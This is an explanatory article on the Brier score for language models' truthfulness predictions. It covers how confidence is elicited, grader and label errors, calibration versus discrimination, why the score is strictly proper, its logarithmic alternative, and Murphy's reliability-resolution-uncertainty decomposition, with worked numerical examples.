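# The Brier score for predictions of truthfulness, and why it is hard to compare across models of different capability

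## What a truthfulness prediction is and where its label comes from

A truthfulness prediction is a probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer or statement is true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce these probabilities for their own answers, for statements they are given, and for events that have not happened yet. The probabilities are useful because a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one, and people can't check every answer. The Brier score measures how close the probabilities are to the truth. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. Researchers also use it to rank models, which is difficult because models differ both in how often they are right and in how well they can tell when they are right.

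### One question from start to finish

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that much of the later work builds on, includes the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" Suppose the model answers "James Monroe", and a second step produces a probability of 0.3 that this answer is correct. A grader then compares the answer with the reference answer, Thomas Jefferson, and records a 0, which is the label. The squared error between the prediction and the label is 0.09. An evaluation repeats this over hundreds or thousands of questions and averages the squared errors.

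### Five ways to get the probability

The first way to get a prediction is to use the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and at every step it computes a probability for each possible next token. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model the question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and used the probability of "(A)" as the prediction, which they called P(True). On short-answer tasks, this worked better when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question.

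Many companies do not expose token probabilities, so people often ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, told each model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. This takes a single call and works on any chatbot, but the numbers bunch together. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5 and that wrong answers also got high numbers.

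A model's stated confidence also depends heavily on how the request is worded. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence in three formats: a number, a verbal label such as "fairly confident", and a choice between answering and passing. The formats ranked the answers in quite different orders, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing.

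Another option is to ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of matching answers as the prediction. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 7 out of 10 sampled answers agreeing, which makes the prediction 0.7. In the presidents example, the prompt lists five sampled answers, with Jefferson appearing twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each, so Monroe would get 0.2. The method takes a lot of compute because every sample is a complete answer, and it measures how concentrated the model's answers are. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) rightly distinguishes this spread from confidence in one specific answer, because a model can be consistently wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) drew three extra samples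 for each of 99 trivia questions. All three repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before anyone proposes an answer. To estimate it, Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output, called a "head", to the model and trained it on whether the model's own answers were right. They sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The correct value of P(IK) can therefore differ between two models on the same question, whereas the correct label for P(True) depends only on whether the proposed answer is true, such as whether Monroe was the third president.

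The last way is to use a separate predictor instead of the model itself. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) train such predictors, which they call assessors, to forecast from the prompt alone whether another model will succeed.

Papers use these names differently, which can mislead anyone comparing results. Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they asked for P(True) as a number in a second call. Yang, Wu and their co-authors use "P(True)" for a prompt that contains only the question, which makes it a P(IK) in the sense above. The methods also give numbers that are not interchangeable, so a Brier score depends on both the model and how it was asked for a prediction. On those 99 trivia questions, DeepSeek Flash was right 91% of the time, but its P(True) averaged only 0.776.

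### Who decides what is true

A multiple-choice answer is easy to label by checking whether its letter matches the correct one. Free-text answers need a judgement. Phan and colleagues used a second language model, o3-mini, as the judge. It received the question, the response and the reference answer, extracted the final answer and marked it "yes" or "no". It was also told to copy out the stated confidence, or to enter 100 if there was none. Entering 100 can matter because, under a Brier score, a wrong answer with no stated confidence would count as the worst error possible.

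The label therefore records whether a grader judged that an answer matched the reference answer, and either the grader or the reference can be wrong. After two rounds of auditing, Phan and colleagues still estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public question set. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem with easier questions. They took 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia benchmark, and checked by hand every answer that automatic matching had marked wrong. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. After they corrected such cases and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries, measured accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek Flash and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Claude Sonnet 5. Because the audit covered only answers marked wrong, it could only raise accuracy,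 apart from the effect of dropping that question.

Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 graded outputs, and the people agreed with the automatic grader on 195. The other five were correct maths answers that the grader had rejected over formatting. That is a good rate, but errors of this kind can distort the Brier score. If a model gives a true answer a probability of 0.95, the squared error is 0.0025. If the grader wrongly labels that answer false, the squared error becomes 0.9025, and the model looks badly overconfident because of the grader's mistake.

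### A true answer and a good estimate are different things

The label depends only on the question and the answer, not on the stated probability. So a model can be good at answering and bad at estimating whether its answers are true, or the reverse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that always answers correctly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

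The Brier score ranks these two models the same way, giving a perfect 0 to the one that is always wrong and the worst possible score, 1, to the one that is always right. This is because the score measures only the accuracy of the estimates, and the first model's estimates are perfect. But almost anyone with a question would rather have the second model, so it is wrong to call a model "more truthful" because its Brier score is lower.

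### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate can be good in more than one way. Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It gives ten of its answers a 0.9 probability of being true, and seven of those are true. It gives the other ten a probability of 0.6, and six of those are true.

- The base rate is the share of scored answers that are true, here 13 of 20, or 0.65. When a model judges its own answers, the base rate is simply its accuracy.
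- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The model is well calibrated at 0.6, where 60% of the answers are true, and overconfident at 0.9, where only 70% are.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over groups of similar predictions, weighted by group size. Half the answers have a gap of 0 and half a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.10.
- Discrimination is the ability to give true answers higher probabilities than false ones.
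- AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. There are 13 × 7 = 91 such pairs here. The true answer is ahead in 28 and tied in 45, which gives 0.55. Guessing gives 0.5.

This kind of overconfidence is common. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and were right on 79% of questions. ECE depends on how the analyst groups the predictions. One set of predictions in Ghosh and colleagues had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 groups and 0.034 with 10.

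Suppose the model in the example instead gives a probability of 0.65 for all 20 answers. Its ECE falls from 0.10 to 0, because 65% of the answers are true, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. The model is now perfectly calibrated by ECE, but its predictions don't help find the seven false answers. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model that always predicts its average accuracy can look well calibrated. AUROC, in turn, does not measure calibration. Dividing every probability by ten ruins the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

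Real systems show the same split. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared a system called Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on multiple-choice diagnosis questions. Their ECEs were 0.105 and 0.084, a difference that could easily be chance, but their AUROCs were clearly different, at 0.645 and 0.768. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for calibrated confidence during training, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted between a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

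### Shared labels and own labels

For comparing models, the most important fact about an evaluation is whose answers the labels describe. There are three common arrangements.

In one kind of test, every model judges the same fixed statements. Kadavath and colleagues built such a test from multiple-choice questions by taking the correct option and one random wrong option from each, then asking whether each option was true. Half the statements are therefore true, so the base rate is 0.5 for every model, whatever its capability. The statements can also come from the models themselves. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, pool the answers of two models and have both models judge every answer. Either way, the models are scored against the same labels, so any difference in score comes from the probabilities they assign.

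Forecasting contests also score all participants against the same labels, which are set later by what happens. An AI bot in these contests cannot improve its score by changing which events happen. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, puts the same questions about future events to AI bots and professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out luck. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a similar finding that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July: AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test.

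In the remaining arrangement, each model judges its own answers, so each model has its own set of labels. *Humanity's Last Exam* and most studies of stated confidence work this way. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the same 99 trivia questions, and one got nine wrong and the other eight, so their labels differ even though their scores are close. With models further apart in ability, the base rates could be 0.1 and 0.9 even when the prompts are identical.

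Judging one's own answers also seems to be a different task from judging someone else's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it presented it as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's. A good result on fixed statements is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will judge its own answers.

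P(IK) and the separate predictors fall under this last arrangement, because their label is whether a particular model succeeds. Even on the same prompts, two assessors share labels only if they forecast the same model.

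## How the Brier score is computed and why it rewards honest probabilities

As a formula, with q for a prediction, y for its label and N for the number of answers, the average squared difference is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (q − y)²

### Scoring a few answers by hand

The documentation for *brier_score_loss*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, has an example with four cases, which we can treat as four answers from a language model.

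| Prediction | Label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The squared errors add up to 0.15, so the score is 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375. More than half of the total comes from the last answer, because squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. If the model had given that false answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.3, the score would be 0.2175.

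A perfect score of 0 requires a prediction of exactly 1 for every true answer and exactly 0 for every false one. The worst score, 1, requires the reverse. A model that always says 0.5 misses by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25, whatever the labels are. Kadavath and colleagues give 0.25 as the chance score for a choice between two options. With four options, a model that guesses at random and states 25% is right a quarter of the time, so its expected score is:

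0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

This model uses only the number of options, and it still scores below 0.25. So a score below 0.25 doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Why some Brier scores go up to 2

The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote the formula for events with any number of possible outcomes, adding up the squared errors for all of them. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and "no rain" 0.3, and it rains, both probabilities are off by 0.3, so the score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. For yes-or-no events, Brier's version is therefore always exactly double the binary score, and it runs from 0 to 2. His example of ten rain forecasts scores 0.19, which would be 0.095 in the binary form.

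People still use both versions. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gives a score of 0.18 to a 70% forecast of something that then happens. By default, scikit-learn halves the score for yes-or-no labels but keeps the 0-to-2 range when there are three or more classes. With the halving switched off, the four answers above score 0.075 instead of 0.0375. Some authors, such as MacKay (2025) in *Who has the best probabilities?*, also put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

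Mixing up the versions does the most harm with multiple-choice tests, because a paper can score either the single probability that the chosen answer is right or the whole set of probabilities over the options. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.1875 the first way and 0.75 the second way, if the sum isn't halved. A reported score of 0.4 would be worse than always saying 0.5 under the first version, but much better than guessing under the second. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking which version each paper used.

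In the multi-outcome version, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a higher probability can still get a worse score, because the score also depends on how forecasters spread the rest of their probability. MacKay illustrates this with a football match. One person gives a win, a draw and a loss 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 55%, 45% and 0%. The team wins, and the first person gets the better score. This can't happen with only two outcomes, so it is not a problem for truthfulness predictions.

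### Why an honest prediction has the best expected score

Suppose an answer is true with probability t and the forecaster says q. With probability t the label is 1 and the squared error is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − t the label is 0 and the squared error is q². The expected score is therefore:

t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)q² = q² − 2tq + t = (q − t)² + t(1 − t)

The term (q − t)² is zero when q equals t and positive otherwise, and t(1 − t) does not depend on q. So the forecaster gets the lowest expected score only by reporting t, which makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

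If t is 0.7, predicting 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, predicting 0.5 or 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, and predicting 1 has an expected score of 0.30. The squaring is essential. If the score were the plain distance between the prediction and the label, predicting 0.7 would have an expected score of 0.42 and predicting 1 would have an expected score of 0.30, so forecasters would do best by exaggerating. Brier was trying to avoid this kind of problem. He complained that existing ways of checking forecasts led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and he wanted a score that would not influence them in any undesirable way.

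A forecaster doesn't know the true probability t. If it believes the probability is b and reports q, it expects a score of (q − b)² + b(1 − b). This is lowest when q = b, so its best policy is to report its belief, even though that belief may be inaccurate. If a model's best estimate is 0.95 for answers that are true 60% of the time, reporting 0.95 makes its average score 0.35², or about 0.12, worse than reporting 0.6 would. The score also gives no incentive to a model that wasn't trained or selected on it.

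The proof also concerns only the average score, not the chance of coming first. MacKay describes leading his department's football prediction tournament with a few games to go and switching to more cautious probabilities to protect his lead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example. A hidden coin decides whether a long series of flips will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The honest prediction for each flip is 0.5, with a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who always says 2/3 scores about 0.22 if most flips land heads and 0.33 if most land tails, which averages 0.28, worse than the honest score. A second forecaster who always says 1/3 gets the reverse, so one of the two always beats the honest forecaster. A leaderboard with many models can therefore rank first a model that took a gamble and got lucky, even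 though the score is strictly proper.

### The cost that honesty cannot remove

The other term, t(1 − t), remains even when the prediction is exactly right. It is 0.25 when t is 0.5, 0.21 when t is 0.7, and 0.09 when t is 0.9 or 0.1. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) compares the sizes of the two terms. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score. Moving from a case whose true probability is 0.1 to one where it is 0.2 adds 0.07, even if the forecaster is exactly right both times.

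Simulations in the same paper show how misleading this can be. Hoessly drew outcomes from two sets of risks, "Smoke" and "Osteo", modelled on medical prediction problems. Predictions that matched the true Smoke risks had a median score of 0.168, while predictions that were all 0.1 above the true Osteo risks had a median score of 0.064. The biased predictions scored better because the Osteo outcomes were easier to predict. Models that are usually wrong can benefit in the same way when they judge whether their own answers are true.

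For a settled fact, such as that James Monroe wasn't the third president, the probability t is best understood as the share of true answers among those that the forecaster can't tell apart. Suppose a model can identify an answer only as belonging to a group in which 70% are true. Its best prediction is 0.7, with an expected score of 0.21. A better-informed model might distinguish two-thirds of the group, which are 95% likely to be true, from the remaining third, which are only 20% likely. If it reports those probabilities, its expected score is 0.085. Better knowledge can therefore lower the expected score in a way that honesty alone can't, and the three-part split of the Brier score measures that gain as resolution.

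### Comparison with accuracy and the logarithmic score

Accuracy is another way to grade predictions. It treats every prediction of 0.5 or more as "true" and every lower one as "false", and measures how often these match the labels. If an answer is true with probability 0.7, every prediction from 0.5 to 1 has the same expected accuracy, 70%. An honest prediction always gets the best expected accuracy, but an exaggerated one can do equally well, so accuracy is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. Paleka and colleagues think accuracy may be useful as a sanity check but should never be the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

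The logarithmic score is the usual alternative to the Brier score. Written so that lower is better, it is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, as the scores for a false answer show.

| Prediction for a false answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
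| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Raising a prediction from 0.9 to 1 adds at most 0.19 to the Brier penalty. With the logarithmic score, a single wrong answer with a prediction of 1 makes the average infinite. This would be a problem for a test like *Humanity's Last Exam*, where the judge enters a confidence of 100% if the model states none. Researchers who use the logarithmic score usually have to cap the predictions first, and the result depends on the cap they choose.

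Two strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people who forecast the same 21 world events. One forecaster came third under the Brier score but last under the logarithmic score, because they made extreme predictions and some were wrong. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.15. Ten people and 21 events are too few to show how often this happens.

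The rules also differ in how they treat small errors near 0 and 1. MacKay shows that the Brier score penalises a small error equally across the whole range, while the logarithmic penalty grows in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability. If a model states 0.99 for answers that are true 99.9% of the time, the Brier penalty is 0.00008, the same as for stating 0.491 when the true probability is 0.5. The logarithmic penalty is about 40 times as large for the first error as for the second. The Brier score is therefore a poor way to detect the difference between one mistake in a hundred and one in a thousand. However, a bounded penalty is usually more practical for grading chatbots, because they often state very high confidence and the labels contain mistakes.

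### Training forecasters on five proper rules

If every strictly proper rule has the same best answer, training a model on any of them should in principle produce the same forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, giving it only articles from before a cutoff date. The model produced eight forecasts for each question, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. They ran the training once with each of five rules, keeping the data, the number of steps and the other settings the same.

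Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, another classic rule, and two rules from the beta family, which lets the designer choose where in the probability range errors count most. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it near 0.5. The results below cover 965 new questions, with five forecasts for each. Lower logarithmic scores are better here.

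| Trained on | Brier score | Logarithmic score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training on any of the five rules improved the Brier score. Of the test events, 28.5% happened, so predicting 0.285 every time would have scored 0.204. The model trained on the Brier score got the best Brier score and the one trained on the logarithmic score got the best logarithmic score, but their Brier scores differed by only 0.0005. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both conditions with three random seeds, the models trained on the logarithmic score had the better average Brier score, at 0.1651 against 0.1662.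 The average AUROCs were identical. The models trained on the logarithmic score still had the better average ECE, at 0.043 against 0.066, although their worst run, at 0.063, was worse than the best run trained on the Brier score, at 0.059.

Beta(8,8) did worst on both scores and on ECE, probably because it barely distinguishes a prediction of 0.02 from one of 0.1, and many of the right predictions are low in a set where most events don't happen. Merkle and Steyvers call a rule "practically non-strict" when it is strictly proper but so flat that quite different predictions get almost the same score. Beta(8,8) had only one training run, though, so part of its poor result could be chance. On this evidence, training with the Brier score rather than the logarithmic score makes little difference to the final Brier score, but a rule that is nearly flat where most of the predictions lie can do noticeably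 worse.

### The label decides which probability is honest

In the derivation above, t is the probability that the label is 1, which equals the probability that the answer is true only if the labels are always right. If some labels are wrong, the prediction with the best expected score is still t, which reflects the labeling mistakes.

Paleka and colleagues work through the case where each label has the same chance, η, of being flipped. A label of 1 then arises either from a true answer whose label survived or from a false answer whose label flipped, so its probability is:

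(1 − η)t + η(1 − t) = η + (1 − 2η)t

If 5% of labels are flipped, the best prediction is 0.95 for an answer that is certainly true and 0.05 for one that is certainly false. A prediction of 0.5 doesn't change. Error rates of this size are realistic. Paleka and other co-authors had earlier reported that an AI search tool got 1–5% of outcomes wrong when it settled forecasting questions.

Ignoring label noise barely worsens a model's expected Brier score. If 5% of labels are wrong, a model that says 1 for a certainly true answer has an expected score of 0.05, against 0.0475 for saying 0.95. The logarithmic score penalizes this overconfidence much more, with an expected score of 0.35 for saying 0.999 and 0.20 for saying 0.95. The larger problem with the Brier score is that label noise can account for nearly all of a very good model's score, since the model that scores 0.0475 here could have scored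 0 with perfect labels.

Real grading errors often go mostly in one direction. In the check by Ghosh and colleagues, all five mistakes were correct answers that the grader rejected. If a grader rejects a share r of true answers and never accepts a false one, the best prediction for an answer with probability t of being true is (1 − r)t, which is lower than t for every answer that could be true. Training a model on such labels would make it underconfident that its answers are true, even as its Brier score against those labels improved.

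A label can also be accurate but measure something other than what the model was trained to predict, as happens with P(IK). If the model got a question right in 20 of its 30 samples, the training target was in effect 20/30, or 0.67. To compute the Brier score, however, Kadavath and colleagues gave each question a single label, which was 1 if more than half of the samples were correct and 0 otherwise.

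The label for this question is 1, so a predictor that says 0.67, as it was trained to, gets a squared error of 0.11, and one that says 1 gets 0. If they were scored against each of the 30 answers separately, saying 0.67 would do better, with a mean squared error of 0.22 compared with 0.33 for saying 1. The Brier score is strictly proper in both cases, but it rewards different predictions. With the single label, the honest prediction is the probability that the model gets the question right more than half the time, not the probability that its next answer will be right.

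If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a predictor that reported every rate exactly would still score about 0.083 against the thresholded labels. The scores of around 0.15 that Kadavath and colleagues report for P(IK) on trivia questions may therefore include a penalty for predictions that were correct by the training target. The scores also depend on the choice of threshold. For some charts of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that were hard for their model, they lowered the threshold to 0.25. A problem that the model solves 10 times out of 30 then counts as known instead of unknown, which raises the squared error of a 0.33 prediction from 0.11 to 0.44.

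## Splitting the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Two models can get the same Brier score for different reasons. One may state probabilities that are too high, while the other states accurate probabilities but can barely tell its true answers from its false ones. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into parts that keep these problems separate:

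Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

### Deriving the three parts

Murphy's own derivation was long. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a shorter one, which mostly reuses the algebra that showed why honest predictions have the best expected score.

Start by putting all answers with the same stated probability into one group. Suppose the model says q for every answer in a group, and a share f of them are true. The group's average squared error is then the earlier formula for the expected score, with the observed share f in place of the probability t:

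f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = (q − f)² + f(1 − f)

Next, average over the groups, giving each a weight w equal to its share of all the answers:

Brier score = Σ w(q − f)² + Σ w f(1 − f)

The first sum is reliability. To split the second, write ȳ for the base rate, which is the weighted average of the f values. Multiplying out the second sum gives ȳ − Σ w f². The variance of the f values around the base rate is Σ w(f − ȳ)² = Σ w f² − ȳ². Combining the two:

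Σ w f(1 − f) = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ w(f − ȳ)²

The full formula is therefore:

Brier score = Σ w(q − f)² − Σ w(f − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

It holds exactly for any set of predictions and labels, as long as every answer in a group has the same stated probability.

- Reliability, the first term, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that are true. Lower is better, and 0 means perfect calibration. The name suggests the opposite, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, think "miscalibration" would be a better label.
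- Resolution, the second term, measures how far the groups' shares of true answers lie from the base rate. Higher is better. It is 0 if every group has the same share of true answers, and it reaches its maximum, which equals uncertainty, if every group is entirely true or entirely false.
- Uncertainty, the third term, is the variance of the labels. It is also the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. It is 0.25 when half the answers are true and 0 when all or none are. The stated probabilities don't affect it, but a model that judges its own answers does affect it through its accuracy.

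### A worked example with 100 answers

Suppose a model states only two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2.

| Stated probability | Answers | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 48 | 0.20 |

Of the 100 answers, 42 are true, so the base rate is 0.42. The parts are:

Reliability = 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.75)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.009

Resolution = 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.42)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.42)² = 0.0726

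Uncertainty = 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436

Brier score = 0.009 − 0.0726 + 0.2436 = 0.18

Adding up the squared errors directly gives the same result. The 30 true answers at 0.9 contribute 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, and the 10 false ones contribute 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. The 12 true answers at 0.2 contribute 12 × 0.64 = 7.68, and the 48 false ones contribute 48 × 0.04 = 1.92. The total is 18, so the average over the 100 answers is 0.18.

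*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) interprets these numbers by comparing three sets of forecasts for the same answers. The model's original forecasts score 0.18. A recalibrated version, which gives 0.75 wherever the model gave 0.9, scores 0.171. Always giving the base rate, 0.42, scores 0.2436. Reliability is the difference between the first two scores, 0.18 − 0.171 = 0.009, which is how much miscalibration worsens the model's score. Resolution is the difference between the last two, 0.2436 − 0.171 = 0.0726, which is how much the recalibrated model improves on always giving the base rate.

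The model is clearly overconfident when it assigns a probability of 0.9, but fixing that would improve its score by only 5%. It would have to separate its true and false answers better to get well below 0.171.

The groups also show where the miscalibration is. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through 64 forecasts at five levels from 0 to 1, with a score of 0.199 and a reliability of 0.012. About two-thirds of that reliability comes from the eight forecasts of 0, because two of those eight events happened. A developer who saw this pattern in a language model would want to look first at the answers it had given a probability of 0.

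### Calibration and refinement

The derivation passes through a version with only two parts:

Brier score = calibration + refinement

Calibration here is Murphy's reliability term, and refinement is Σ w f(1 − f), which equals uncertainty minus resolution. In the example, refinement is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.171, which is the recalibrated model's score. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits this version to Sanders, who published it a decade before Murphy's, and calls the second part "sharpness". Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that people also use "sharpness" for resolution. This can cause confusion because lower is better for refinement but higher is better for resolution.

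Refinement depends on how the model sorts its answers into groups, not on the probabilities it assigns to them. If the model in the example had assigned 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, refinement would still be 0.171. Refinement therefore measures discrimination, as does AUROC, which would also stay at 0.77.

Unlike AUROC, refinement and resolution don't depend on whether the higher probabilities go to the true answers. Suppose the model swapped its two numbers, assigning 0.2 to the group that is 75% true and 0.9 to the group that is 20% true. Resolution would still be 0.0726, while AUROC would fall to 0.23. The Brier score would rise to 0.586, and the whole increase would come from reliability, which would go from 0.009 to 0.415. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that assigns 0 to every true answer and 1 to every false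 one, and so has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible Brier score. High resolution therefore shows that the stated probabilities carry information about which answers are true, but a user may have to recalibrate or even reverse them before relying on them.

Resolution also depends on which outcome counts as "true". Suppose the 100 answers are statements, and someone rewrites the 60 in the lower group as their negations. A consistent model would assign these a probability of 0.8, and 48 of the 60 would be true. The model's knowledge and Brier score do not change, but the base rate becomes 0.78, uncertainty falls from 0.2436 to 0.1716, resolution falls from 0.0726 to 0.0006, and AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.47.

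Merkle and Hartman ran into this problem with a forecasting tournament whose questions ranged from elections to disease outbreaks. The choice of which outcome to call "A" and which to call "B" was arbitrary but changed the components of the score, so they averaged the results over different labellings. The problem doesn't arise when a model judges its own answers, because "true" means the same thing for every answer. It can arise with sets of true-or-false statements and with questions about future events.

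Merkle and Hartman also point out that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, one can't be better than the other on both calibration and discrimination. This follows from the formula if both have the same labels, because uncertainty is then the same for both. A forecaster with higher resolution must therefore have worse reliability by the same amount.

### Other scores and better-informed forecasters

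DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1982 that other proper scores for two outcomes can be split in a similar way, and Bröcker extended this to any finite number of outcomes. His version uses the entropy of a probability, which is the expected score of a forecaster who correctly states it, and the divergence, which is the extra expected score from stating something else. For the Brier score, these are f(1 − f) and (q − f)², the two terms in the derivation above. For any strictly proper score, uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate, reliability is the average divergence between the stated probabilities and the observed shares, and resolution is the average divergence between the base rate and the observed shares.

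Applied to the 100 answers, the logarithmic score splits as follows.

| Part | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| Resolution | 0.0726 | 0.155 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2436 | 0.680 |
| Total score | 0.18 | 0.562 |

Overconfidence cancels about 12% of the model's gain from resolution under the Brier score, and about 24% under the logarithmic score, because the logarithmic score penalizes the ten confident mistakes more heavily. So even the relative size of the calibration problem depends on the scoring rule.

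Bröcker also made precise the idea that a better-informed forecaster should do better. Forecaster A is "sufficient" for forecaster B if adding random noise to A's predictions can produce predictions that relate to the outcomes just as B's do. This means that A's predictions contain all the information about the outcomes that B's contain. Bröcker proved that if A is sufficient for B, A's resolution is at least as high as B's under every strictly proper score.

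In the earlier example, only the better-informed model could split a group of answers of which 70% were true. Both models were perfectly calibrated, so the improvement in expected score from 0.21 to 0.085 came entirely from a 0.125 gain in resolution.

This guarantee applies to resolution, not to the total score. Suppose a model sorts the 100 answers into the same two groups as before but assigns them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. Its resolution is still 0.0726, but its reliability is 0.119 and its score is 0.290. Always predicting 0.42 gives a better score, 0.2436, even though the model's forecasts distinguish true answers from false ones much better. Bröcker also notes that when neither forecaster is sufficient for the other, their ranking may depend on the scoring rule.

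### What binning does to the parts

The derivation requires all answers in a group to have exactly the same stated probability. This works well when a chatbot states its confidence in words or round numbers, because the same few values recur. With token probabilities, nearly every answer gets its own value, such as 0.8713 or 0.9046, and therefore its own group. The share of true answers in a group of one is either 0 or 1. Prati and Johari show that when every group has only one answer, reliability equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, whatever the model's real strengths and weaknesses.

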